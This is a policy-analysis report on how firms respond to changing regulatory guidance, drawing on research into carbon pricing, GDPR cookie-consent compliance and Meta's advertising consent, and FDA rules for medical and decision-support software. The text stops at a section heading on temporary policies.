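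### What firms do when climate rules are uncertain

Most research on how firms respond to uncertain rules concerns climate policy, especially carbon pricing. These rules are binding, so a firm usually risks more by ignoring them than by ignoring guidance. The findings are useful mainly for checking whether firms respond to uncertainty as the models predict.

The clearest test is an experiment by Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Firms Invest Green?*. In February 2026, they asked 830 German manufacturers about a possible investment to cut their carbon emissions. Each firm saw five scenarios, with a randomly chosen carbon price between €50 and €200 a tonne and a randomly chosen range of uncertainty around it. The firms rated how likely they were to invest on an eleven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −5 to +5.

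The average rating was +1.00 when the price was certain, but −0.32 when it could fall anywhere between zero and double the expected figure. Firms were about as willing to invest at a certain price of €50 as at an expected price of €175 with that much uncertainty. Firms that saw a high risk of the government reversing its policy responded about half as strongly to higher prices as firms that saw a low risk. Firms that found climate policy credible were much keener to invest overall, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so it may be that firms that already favour green investment trust climate policy more.

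What managers say about an imaginary project may differ from what they do with real money. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that produced 80% of Germany's electricity while the rules of the European emissions trading scheme were still unsettled. The companies did not necessarily postpone their investments, for three reasons:

- They wanted to secure resources that would help them compete.
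- They could make use of resources they already had.
- They wanted to relieve outside pressure to act.

*Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Environmental Strategy* (2007), an earlier version of the study, found that the companies had intended to postpone investments but then had sufficient reasons not to. In the comply-or-wait test, the first two reasons make delay expensive, so r could even be negative, and outside pressure adds to L. The companies' behaviour therefore fits the test, but an outsider looking only at regulatory uncertainty would have predicted too much waiting. The results of the German experiment may be misleading for the same reason.

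The 2007 version also found that uncertainty can speed up investment if firms expect a sudden change in how well they can plan. For instance, if the rules are fixed until a certain date but may change after that, a firm may want to finish its project while it still knows what they are.

Australia's carbon price shows what happens when firms expect a government to drop a rule entirely. Parliament passed the scheme in 2011, and from July 2012 large emitters had to pay A$23 a tonne. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to repeal it if he won the 2013 election, and his coalition led most polls throughout 2012. In *Constraining or enabling green capability development?*, Teeter and Sandberg (2017) interviewed the managers responsible for compliance at 19 organisations in 2012 and checked their answers against more than 1,000 pages of company reports and other documents. The organisations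 concentrated on short-term investments and coping with the uncertainty, and did not develop lasting ways to reduce emissions. The scheme ended in 2014.

The organisations could not wait, because the charge was already law, but they could avoid investments that would pay off only if the carbon price lasted, much as the firm in the example did only the half of the work that would last. The study covered 19 organisations and had no comparison group facing a secure carbon price, so it can't show how much they would otherwise have invested. But the scheme was unusually close to a pure case of expected repeal, and the organisations behaved as the theory predicts.

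Firms also differ in how they deal with the same uncertainty. For *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate* (2011), Engau and Hoffmann surveyed companies worldwide about the climate rules that would follow the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit emissions. They classified the companies' strategies as offensive, defensive or passive, and found four common combinations. "Daredevils" used only offensive strategies, "coordinators" added defensive ones, "hedgers" used all three types, and "gamblers" did nothing in particular about the uncertainty.

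The companies that felt most uncertain used the widest range of strategies, and those most likely to be affected by future rules responded most actively. Predicting that a firm with a lot at stake will simply comply or wait is therefore too simple, because the firm may well prepare for one version of the rule while lobbying for another. A firm that does nothing may just expect the rule to have little effect on it.

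### What the models leave out

The comply-or-wait test counts only what a firm loses before the next revision. A bank that annoys its examiner may face consequences long after that, so a forecast that leaves out reputation will overestimate how much firms wait.

The models also treat a firm as one person comparing costs. Regulatory affairs staff who regard guidance as law may never make that comparison, and so comply even when waiting would be cheaper. A firm without such staff may fail to comply because nobody has read the guidance. C also depends on whether a firm already has a compliance team. If it does, an extra task may cost it little, so two firms of the same size can face very different costs.

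A firm that waits may lose more to competitors than it expects. Pindyck mentions that a firm sometimes has to invest quickly to get in before a rival. Marcus and colleagues give the example of American carmakers, which decided to wait and see when the price of oil rose 400% within weeks in the early 1970s. The carmakers then needed years to develop more efficient models, and lost market share to foreign companies.

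Competitors can also make waiting safer. An agency can easily single out one firm that ignores its guidance, but it will struggle to act against a whole industry. Suppose each firm would lose $5 million by waiting alone, but only $2 million if all the others waited too. With a threshold of $3.5 million, each firm should comply if it expects the others to comply, and wait if it expects them to wait. The industry could therefore end up doing either, with no change in the costs or the rule. To predict which will happen, an analyst needs to find out what firms expect their competitors to do, and should pay particular attention to the first large firms to act.

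## Telling early compliance from compliance on paper: data protection

Outsiders rarely see how a firm complies with a rule, but websites are an exception. Anyone can load a page, read its privacy policy, count the companies that receive data about the visitor and check what happens after a click on "reject". Researchers have done this for thousands of European sites since 2018. Their measurements show when sites acted, whether the changes lasted and whether visitors got a real choice.

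### How the rules on tracking changed

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies remember what is in a shopping cart, and others let advertising companies recognise the same person across sites. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires consent for any cookie that the service doesn't strictly need. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Trevisan and colleagues, which found that 49% of sites placed cookies before getting consent. The share of sites breaking the rule did not change over four years.

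The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in spring 2016 and enforceable from 25 May 2018, raised the standard for consent. Consent now has to be a free, specific and informed choice made through a clear action, so boxes ticked in advance don't count. The regulation is binding, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, but it doesn't describe what a free choice looks like on a screen. Regulators have tried to fill that gap with guidance, which they have revised repeatedly. Their joint body finished its guidelines on consent on 10 April 2018, six weeks before the GDPR became enforceable. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), updated them in May 2020 to make clear that scrolling down a page is never consent.

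The French regulator, CNIL, had accepted since 2013 that people who kept browsing had agreed to cookies. It withdrew that view in July 2019 but gave sites time to adapt. Campaigners challenged this grace period in France's highest administrative court and lost. In 2020 advertisers and publishers persuaded the same court to strike out CNIL's blanket ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse cookies. That October CNIL published revised guidance and a recommendation that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them. It gave sites until the end of March 2021 to comply. A French site could therefore keep its old banner for about twenty months after the regulator declared it inadequate, while a site that rebuilt its banner promptly in 2019 risked having to redo some of the work.

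In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tightened its guidance in the same month as CNIL, without a formal grace period. It treats a banner as non-compliant if the design favours "agree" over "reject" or puts the reject option in a "more information" section. In January 2025 it added guidance on sites that ask visitors to accept tracking or pay. Parliament loosened the underlying law later that year, so sites no longer need consent for some low-risk cookies, such as those that count visitors.

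The EU may loosen its rules too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. One article of the proposal could have rid Europe of cookie banners by having browsers pass on each user's choice. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that national governments moved to delete that article after intensive lobbying.

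The Council, which represents those governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Its text would drop the consent requirement for cookies that measure contextual advertising or limit how often a person sees an advertisement. Sites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). None of this is law yet. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that every line could still change. An operator thinking of rebuilding a site's cookie banner has a reason to wait, especially if the site mainly uses cookies the Council wants to exempt.

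### When sites acted, and whether it lasted

In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) tracked websites before and after the GDPR deadline. Between January and October 2018 they repeatedly checked the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 sites in all. They also used the Internet Archive to recover earlier versions of the sites' privacy policies.

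Sites had two years to prepare, but more than 60% made no change to their policies in 2016 or 2017, and half updated them in the month before the deadline. Another 118 sites, which had not changed their policies since early 2016, updated them in the weeks after the deadline. The share of sites with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% at the end of May. It rose only about one more percentage point by the autumn.

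These dates probably make sites look less prepared than they were. A privacy policy has to describe what a firm does now, so a firm that had worked on its systems for a year might still publish the new text in the last week. The final guidelines on consent arrived in April, which also gave firms a reason to wait.

But publishing a new policy is one of the easiest parts of compliance, and the researchers found little sign of harder work. Sites used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services in January, and the figure had not changed significantly by June. Only 37 sites started asking for explicit consent before tracking people, although 146 stopped using trackers altogether. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,603 in late May 2018, even though the law requires concise notices. Seventy-three sites had a cookie notice but no privacy policy.

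Many sites later bought consent management platforms from specialist suppliers. These products show a pop-up notice, record the visitor's choice and pass it on to advertising companies. They appeared in early 2018, according to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025). *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) attributes their appeal partly to the burden of keeping up with changing regulations.

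Hils, Woods and Böhme (2020), in *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web*, used 161 million automated page visits to trace how consent management software spread. They estimate that the number of sites using it doubled between June 2018 and June 2019, and doubled again by June 2020. If few sites dropped the software, about three-quarters of those that had it in June 2020 adopted it after the deadline. Some of these later adopters already had a home-made notice, which the software replaced.

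Changes that sites made on time did not always last. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the deadline, sites cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, and the effect persisted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators were watching most closely.

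Sites used fewer vendors in June 2018, but the drop had almost disappeared by December, so a researcher who counted only in June would have reported a success. Sites may have held back until they saw how strictly regulators would enforce the law. Vendors may also have changed their products to comply, so a site that started using them again was not necessarily complying less. Degeling and colleagues did not find the drop, but they compared only January with June, studied fewer sites, and counted only services on a list that ad blockers use.

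### What visitors could choose

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined the pop-ups on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in Britain. All 680 used software from one of five leading suppliers. The researchers tested three conditions that they regarded as the legal minimum:

- Visitors have to agree through a clear action. On 32.5% of sites, something else counted as agreement, such as scrolling, closing the pop-up or merely visiting the site.
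- Rejecting everything has to take no more clicks than accepting everything. Only 12.6% of sites met this condition, and half had no "reject all" button.
- Sites may not tick optional boxes in advance, but 56.2% did.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. True compliance was probably lower, because the researchers did not check whether the explanations were adequate or whether one button was more prominent than the other.

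Some of these sites may have been late rather than evasive. The ICO had explained its view of reject buttons only two months earlier. The pre-ticked boxes are harder to excuse, because the text of the GDPR has ruled them out since 2016.

Results also varied by supplier. Among sites using QuantCast's software, 26.2% met the conditions, while none of those using Crownpeak's did. The researchers could not tell whether suppliers had encouraged the bad settings, sites had chosen them, or sites had failed to install updates. Whatever the cause, they suggest that regulators could reach many sites at once by dealing with a few suppliers.

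Sites had a commercial reason to make it harder to refuse consent. In a separate experiment, Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them different pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The group was small and mostly students, so the exact figure may not hold for everyone, but even a much smaller effect would make money for a site that depends on advertising.

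Other studies found similar problems. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) examined 300 consent notices on news sites by hand. All but three used "dark patterns", designs that steer or trick people into a choice, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Matte, Bielova and Santos, whom Nouwens and colleagues cite, found that pop-ups on 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent advertisers a signal of consent before the visitor had chosen anything. This is stronger evidence of paper compliance than an awkward button, because it doesn't depend on a judgment about good design.

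More recent checks by the ICO suggest the problem has lasted. In January 2025 it said it had reviewed Britain's 200 most popular sites and raised concerns with 134 of them. Its tests differed from those of Nouwens and colleagues, so we can't infer a trend from the two results.

Sites responded faster when a regulator approached them individually. In November 2023 the ICO wrote to 53 of the 100 most popular sites and gave them 30 days to fix their banners. By the end of January 2024, 38 had done so, more than four years after the guidance came out. In France, CNIL fined Google €150 million at the end of 2021, nine months after the grace period ended. *Cookiescanner* (2023) links the fine to a reject option that users could reach only with an extra click. Google began adding a "reject all" button in April 2022.

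### Whether vague rules lead to paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known account of paper compliance in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but did not specify what an employer had to do to prevent it. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, policies and grievance procedures, which demonstrated good faith but could leave hiring and promotion much as before. Personnel specialists then spread these measures from firm to firm. In later work, Edelman found that judges had come to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped to define what the law required of them.

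Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied this account to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He described companies whose privacy staff turned broad legal duties into checklists and impact assessments, or bought software marketed as ensuring compliance, while the engineers who designed the products worked largely as before.

Cookie pop-ups fit much of this account. They are highly visible, specialist suppliers spread them, and many did little to limit tracking. But European courts and regulators have not accepted them as readily as American judges accepted grievance procedures, and have rejected both pre-ticked boxes and implied consent. Another part of the Digital Omnibus offers a closer parallel. KIberblick points out that AI developers often train their models on personal data without consent, relying on a legal ground that has been open to dispute, and that the Council's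 text would write this practice into the GDPR.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan came to nearly the opposite conclusion about vagueness in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine American chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field. The officers credited much of their companies' efforts to the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and kept applying that phrase to new conduct. State laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches added to the pressure. Companies could more easily have handed a detailed rulebook to a junior lawyer. Because nobody could be sure what the commission would object to next, they needed an expert to anticipate it, and that expert gained a say in product design.

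Accounts from nine admired officers can show that this happens, but not that it is common, and people tend to describe their own jobs as influential. Waldman interviewed engineers and designers for an earlier article and found that the officers' ideas often had not reached them. Bamberger and Mulligan's later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), compares the United States with four European countries and finds similarly deep involvement in Germany, but more attention to formal paperwork in France and Spain.

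Both accounts can be right about different firms. A vague rule gives a firm reason to do more than the minimum if it fears the regulator and has someone inside with the authority to act on that fear. Otherwise, it gives the firm room to do less. But vagueness can't be the whole explanation for the pop-ups, because more than half of the sites Nouwens and colleagues examined broke a clear rule against pre-ticked boxes. Weak enforcement and the value of the data better explain those violations.

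### How Meta changed its advertising

The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried three of them for its personalised advertising. It began in 2018 with contract, arguing that personalised advertisements were a necessary part of the service users had signed up for. In October 2019 the EDPB published guidelines that rejected this argument as a general rule. Meta kept relying on contract for more than three years afterwards. Meta (2023) defends this by pointing out that regulators had not objected in earlier assessments of its services, and that they disagreed among themselves until the end.

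The EDPB settled the disagreement in December 2022 with binding decisions that obliged the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator, to find against the company. The Irish commission announced fines of €390 million in January 2023. On 5 April, Meta changed its legal basis to "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Meta gave users some additional options, but its advertising went on much as before, and it assured advertisers that the change would not affect how they or users experienced its products.

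This arrangement did not last long either. On 4 July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta in a German competition case. On 14 July Norway's regulator banned the company from using either contract or legitimate interests for behavioural advertising, though only in Norway and for three months. Meta said on 1 August that it intended to ask for consent, but gave no date. On 27 October the EDPB ordered a ban across the European Economic Area, having found that Meta was still breaking the law and had not complied with the decisions of the previous December (EDPB, 2023). The board's general guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), came out in final form in November 2026, more than three years after Meta had tried that basis and given it up.

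Three days after the board's order, Meta announced that from November 2023 users could either accept personalised advertisements or pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, to see none. Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023) relies on a passage in the July judgment that the company read as approving subscriptions as a way to obtain consent. The company was also preparing for the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on very large platforms. The change was late under data protection law, but it came before the Act's duties began to apply in March 2024.

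The EDPB said in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms could rarely obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. In July, the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the offer broke the Digital Markets Act. That November, Meta cut the subscription price by 40% and added a free version with "less personalized ads", some of which users could not skip for a few seconds. Meta complained that regulators were demanding more than the law required.

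Here Meta acted before a binding decision forced it to, so guidance may have had some influence. But the Commission had already opened a formal case that could lead to a large fine, and the opinion had been out for seven months.

On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Meta's original offer had broken the law and fined the company €200 million (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). It did not yet rule on the November 2024 version. Meta then proposed only limited changes, and in June the Commission warned of daily fines, according to RTÉ. In December, Meta agreed to let users choose between sharing all their data and sharing less. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) calls this the first such choice on Meta's networks, although Meta had been advertising a less personalised option for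 a year.

Meta's new screens appeared in January 2026. BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by a federation of European consumer groups, acknowledges one clear improvement, which is that Meta had removed a screen telling people they were "all set" before they reached the choice between more and less personalised advertisements. But people still reached that choice only after choosing between paying and seeing advertisements. Those who picked the less personalised version still got advertising breaks, and BEUC thought existing users would probably find the more personalised version already selected.

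BEUC had coordinated complaints against Meta, so it is hardly neutral. But it published screenshots that readers can check. Figures on how many users choose each option would be more informative, and the Commission has said it will ask for evidence on uptake.

Meta changed its legal basis twice, each time after a binding decision or a court judgment. Guidelines that threatened its main source of income had no visible effect until a regulator turned them into an order. The fines were small for a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion. The bans and the threat of daily penalties probably mattered more, because Meta could not pay once and carry on. Firms that need a regulator's approval before they can sell anything, such as drug companies, usually comply much sooner.

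### Signs to look for

Timing and substance need separate checks, because a firm can put up a useless notice months ahead of a deadline.

| What to check | Early compliance | Late compliance | Paper compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the change | Before the deadline, sometimes while guidance is still a draft | After the deadline, often after a letter, fine or ruling | Any time, often in the last few weeks |
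| What changes | The notice and the use of data | The same, but later | The notice, the policy or the legal basis, but not the use of data |
| What happens when a user refuses | Tracking stops, and refusing is as easy as accepting | The same, once the firm has acted | Refusing takes more effort, or tracking continues anyway |
| Six months later | The change is still there | The change is still there | The firm may have quietly reversed it |

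To use these signs, an official needs to take measurements before the authority announces the expectation, just after the deadline and about six months later. The first measurement lets the official tell firms that have always complied from those that have just started, and the last shows whether a change was temporary, as the fall in vendors in 2018 was.

It also helps to test what a firm does with data before reading its policies. Meta's switch to legitimate interests in April 2023 looked like a response to the regulator's order, but Meta itself said the product stayed the same. These checks are most reliable when an expectation is specific enough for a firm to fail it, and the vague wording in some AI companies' safety frameworks makes failure harder to identify.

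A firm that prepared for a year and published at the last minute can have the same public dates as one that copied a template the night before. A regulator with the power to ask for supplier contracts, engineering plans and budgets can tell them apart, because the first firm's records should show work on the systems themselves well before the new notice went up.

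## Recognising when firms wait for the next revision: medical software

A product that a company has put off leaves nothing to check, unlike a cookie banner, which anyone can see by loading the website. Medical software is a good place to look for such delays. The FDA has revised its guidance on which programs count as medical devices so often since 2011 that a company can usually expect another version. Research on older kinds of device also gives some idea of the harm unclear requirements do.

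### How the FDA decides whether software is a device

Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The same heart-rate program can be a medical device if a company sells it for detecting an irregular heartbeat, and an ordinary consumer product if the company sells it for pacing a run.

A device maker's obligations depend on the device's risk. For the lowest-risk devices (Class I), the maker generally only has to register with the FDA. For most moderate-risk devices (Class II), it has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, a process known as 510(k) clearance. High-risk devices (Class III) generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost at $24 million for clearance and $75 million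 for approval.

In December 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excludes software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excludes some clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. To be excluded, clinical decision support must work from medical information about the patient and must not analyse medical images or signals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the other two criteria: the software must support or provide recommendations to a professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for them and not rely primarily on the software.

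Enforcement discretion creates a middle category of products that are, or may be, devices but that the FDA chooses not to regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* distinguishes an app that encourages healthy living, which is not a device, from a low-risk gadget with the same purpose, which depends on the FDA's discretion. Neither company faces any FDA requirements today, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that the FDA can withdraw its discretion from a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary. The gadget maker therefore has more reason to worry about the next revision.

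### Fifteen years of revisions

The FDA has drawn these lines in three sets of guidance, covering mobile apps, general wellness products and clinical decision support.

| Date | Guidance | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Mobile apps, draft | The FDA proposed to regulate only apps that serve as accessories to medical devices or turn a phone into one |
| September 2013 | Mobile apps, final | It kept this approach and listed many apps it would leave alone, such as those that help patients keep track of a condition |
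| February 2015 | Mobile apps, update | Apps that only store, transfer or display data from medical devices moved out |
| July 2016 | Wellness, final | Low-risk products for purposes such as fitness, sleep and weight control stayed out |
| December 2017 | Decision support, draft | Software for professionals stayed out if they could check the basis for its advice |
| September 2019 | Mobile apps and wellness, updates | Some software moved from enforcement discretion to "not a device", as the Cures Act required |
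| September 2019 | Decision support, second draft | The FDA offered discretion for some advice on non-serious conditions, even if professionals could not check its basis |
| September 2022 | Decision support, final | That offer disappeared. Software that gives a single recommendation, a risk score for a specific disease or advice on an urgent decision moved in |
| September 2022 | Mobile apps, update | The FDA brought the text into line with the new decision-support guidance |
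| January 2026 | Decision support, revision | Some software that gives a single recommendation moved into enforcement discretion |
| January 2026 | Wellness, revision | Some sensors that estimate blood pressure and similar measurements moved out |

Until 2019 the FDA mostly loosened its expectations, so developers of decision-support software had reason to expect lenient final guidance. *CDS Coalition Seeks to Reverse FDA Final Guidance for CDS* (2023), a blog post by Enzyme, which sells compliance software to device makers, describes the final 2022 guidance as a drastic departure from the 2019 draft, for instance in how it defined medical information about a patient. Developers that had designed their products around the draft had complied early with a version that never took effect.

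The 2026 revision gave developers limited security. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA kept its 2022 reading of the statute and added only enforcement discretion for cases where a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The agency did not define "clinically appropriate". It also removed most of its language about urgent decisions, according to the National Law Review.

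Companies had little warning of either revision, because the FDA issued both on 6 January without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of this size. Twenty-three days later, the agency replaced the new decision-support text with another version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). The newsletter The Compliance Signal reported in *FDA Overhauls Digital Health Oversight* (2026) that the commissioner planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's digital health guidance. A company that believes this report has good reason to put off work that only the current text requires.

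### What unclear procedures cost the first company

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the health economist Ariel Stern measured the disadvantage of going first by comparing how long the FDA took to approve the first device of each type with how long it took to approve later ones. The paper grew out of her dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), and used FDA records of high-risk devices that had won premarket approval. The working paper covered 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). These approvals fell under 249 product codes, one for each type of device.

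The first device spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the next company's device, a difference of 7.2 months. Earlier studies of drugs had found that the first of its kind was approved faster than later ones. Stern estimated that the delay costs a device company more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new device to market. It also uses up 16% to 21% of the time the company can expect to have the market to itself, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

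The delay could be because reviewers need time to understand a new technology, or because neither they nor the company know what evidence an application should contain. Stern separated the two explanations by looking at devices that were new to the FDA's filing system but familiar to its reviewers. Implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, first won approval in 1983. From 1998, the FDA put some modified defibrillators under a new product code. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that these also took longer to approve, even though the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years. Stern found that a product's technological novelty was largely unrelated to its review time. The Washington Diplomat quotes her as saying the pattern suggested "something more administrative in the delays".

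If unclear procedure was the problem, guidance should have helped. Stern looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The reduction ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for stents that release a drug. Nine documents is a small sample, and the FDA chose when to publish each one. It may have published them after its reviewers had settled on a method, in which case some of the improvement would have come without the guidance. The defibrillator evidence supports the same explanation and doesn't depend on when guidance came out.

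These findings give a company a reason to let a competitor go first. The competitor spends the extra months working out with the FDA what counts as good evidence, and later applicants benefit from the answer. Companies with little money do seem to go first less often. Their share of first entrants was 25% to 52% lower than their share of later ones. But the figures can't show whether these companies chose to wait or could not afford the delay.

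### What device makers did after the FDA relaxed its requirements

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what happened when the FDA moved entire device types into a lower class. Reclassification is a binding legal change, so the stakes are higher than with most guidance, but it offers a rare chance to see how companies respond when a requirement is eased.

In twelve cases, the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Rogers compared each type with similar devices whose class did not change, and with others that the FDA reclassified later. New patents and submissions to the FDA rose by at least 140%, and by more than 300% in some comparisons. Companies that had never submitted a device before had been entering at about one per device type every ten years, and that rate rose roughly sevenfold.

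The timing of the increase helps to recognise waiting. Submissions jumped at once, while patents rose gradually, as one would expect if companies had only just started their research. Rogers suggests that some companies had held back finished products because approval was too expensive, while others could adapt existing products, speed up ones already in testing or bring over devices first launched in Europe.

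These companies were probably not holding out for a particular revision, even though shelving a finished product looks like waiting. The industry regarded reclassifications as unpredictable, and the FDA took nearly ten years to reclassify soft contact lenses. The FDA usually announced a change about two years before it took effect, so companies that were timing their applications should have submitted fewer in those two years. Rogers found no significant drop, but with only about one submission per device type per year, a small one would be easy to miss.

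Cost and inexperience explain more than strategic waiting does. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews, but by only about 50% among those with the most. Cases where a company had petitioned for the reclassification look more like strategic waiting. In those cases, patent filings jumped in the year of the announcement, and the long-run effect was more than twice as large. The petitioners presumably had plans ready.

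Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I, where companies no longer needed clearance. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%, and prices for medical procedures using these devices fell by 32%. Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this fall mainly to lawsuits, because companies that no longer need clearance lose a legal defence based on having complied with federal requirements. Larger companies, which have more to lose in court, improved more than small ones. Companies kept that defence when devices moved from Class III to Class II, and hospitalisations did not fall in the same way. The preferred comparison suggests that they rose, though the results are not consistent. In both groups, the FDA had picked devices it already considered relatively safe.

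### How far the findings apply to software

Both studies mostly concern established physical products, such as stents and contact lenses. Stern's sample comes entirely from the highest-risk class, whereas 99% of the devices the FDA has regulated are moderate-risk, according to *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024). *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies the 34% figure to medical software in Europe, but there is little reason to expect the same figure there.

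The same problem probably affects software, since a company that doesn't know what evidence the FDA wants can waste a clinical study just as a stent maker can. But a software company can rewrite a feature or its marketing in weeks, and the FDA can agree in advance to some changes to AI devices. A revision therefore usually wastes less of the company's work, which weakens the case for waiting. Software companies, unlike stent makers, can also sell the product as something other than a medical device. They often argue about whether they need a review at all, which Stern's measure, the time companies spend in review, doesn't cover.

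### Decision-support software after the 2022 tightening

In February 2023, five months after the FDA published its final guidance, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw it. The coalition's members included both software developers that the FDA had never regulated and established device makers, according to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*. The coalition argued that the FDA was claiming powers that Congress had taken away in the Cures Act. It wanted the agency to say that software could recommend a single diagnosis or treatment and remain unregulated, and that software would not automatically count as a device because the decision it supported was urgent.

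The coalition's lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, said the petition was meant to start a dialogue (RAPS, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). In June the coalition wrote to the commissioner to get a reaction, and in July a law professor, Barbara Evans, filed a second petition against the guidance (McCarty, 2023). The FDA's revision of January 2026 partly met both of the coalition's main requests. By then the agency had a new commissioner who favoured deregulation, so the petition may have had little influence on the revision.

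The coalition was clearly contesting the guidance. It is harder to tell whether its members were also waiting, because a trade group can petition while one member applies for clearance, another removes a feature and a third carries on as before. Carrying on may have looked fairly safe. In March 2023, Enzyme wrote that the immediate question was whether the FDA was enforcing the new guidance at all. A company that kept selling then was relying on weak enforcement, whatever it thought of the law. To show that a company was waiting, an analyst would need evidence that it had held a product back, such as a finished feature that it switched on soon after January 2026.

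Some companies welcomed the 2022 text. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to find heart conditions, both said the added clarity helped. A company that already plans to seek clearance can gain from strict but clear guidance, because competitors will have to bear the same cost.

Guessing wrong was expensive whether a developer complied early or waited. Suppose a developer redesigned its software in 2022 to list several treatments instead of recommending one. If only one treatment was clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer required that work after January 2026. But a developer that held its product back until then lost more than three years of sales.

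### WHOOP between the warning and the revision

WHOOP disputed the FDA's view of its blood-pressure feature before there was any revision to wait for. It disagreed publicly the day after the FDA's July 2025 warning letter, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025). The FDA had held that the feature would be too risky for the wellness policy even if WHOOP intended it purely for wellness, because high blood pressure is the most common modifiable risk factor for cardiovascular disease in the United States. Covington notes that the agency later repeated its general position in a public safety communication.

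WHOOP also relied on the FDA being slow to act. There is no sign that the agency went to court in the eleven months before it closed the case. But a company that relies only on weak enforcement usually keeps quiet, and WHOOP did not. It could be open partly because the feature was one part of a larger product, and a ban on it would not have ended the business.

The evidence for waiting is weaker. WHOOP had no draft to work from, and Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* describes the January revision as unexpected. If WHOOP had only been waiting, it could have switched the feature off and kept it ready. After the revision, it modified the product before the FDA closed the case, although it had always maintained that the device rules did not apply. It was apparently willing to make changes in return for certainty, and might have made them earlier if the FDA had offered the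 same terms in July. Internal plans from the autumn of 2025 would show whether it had expected those terms.

### A temporary policy with an end date

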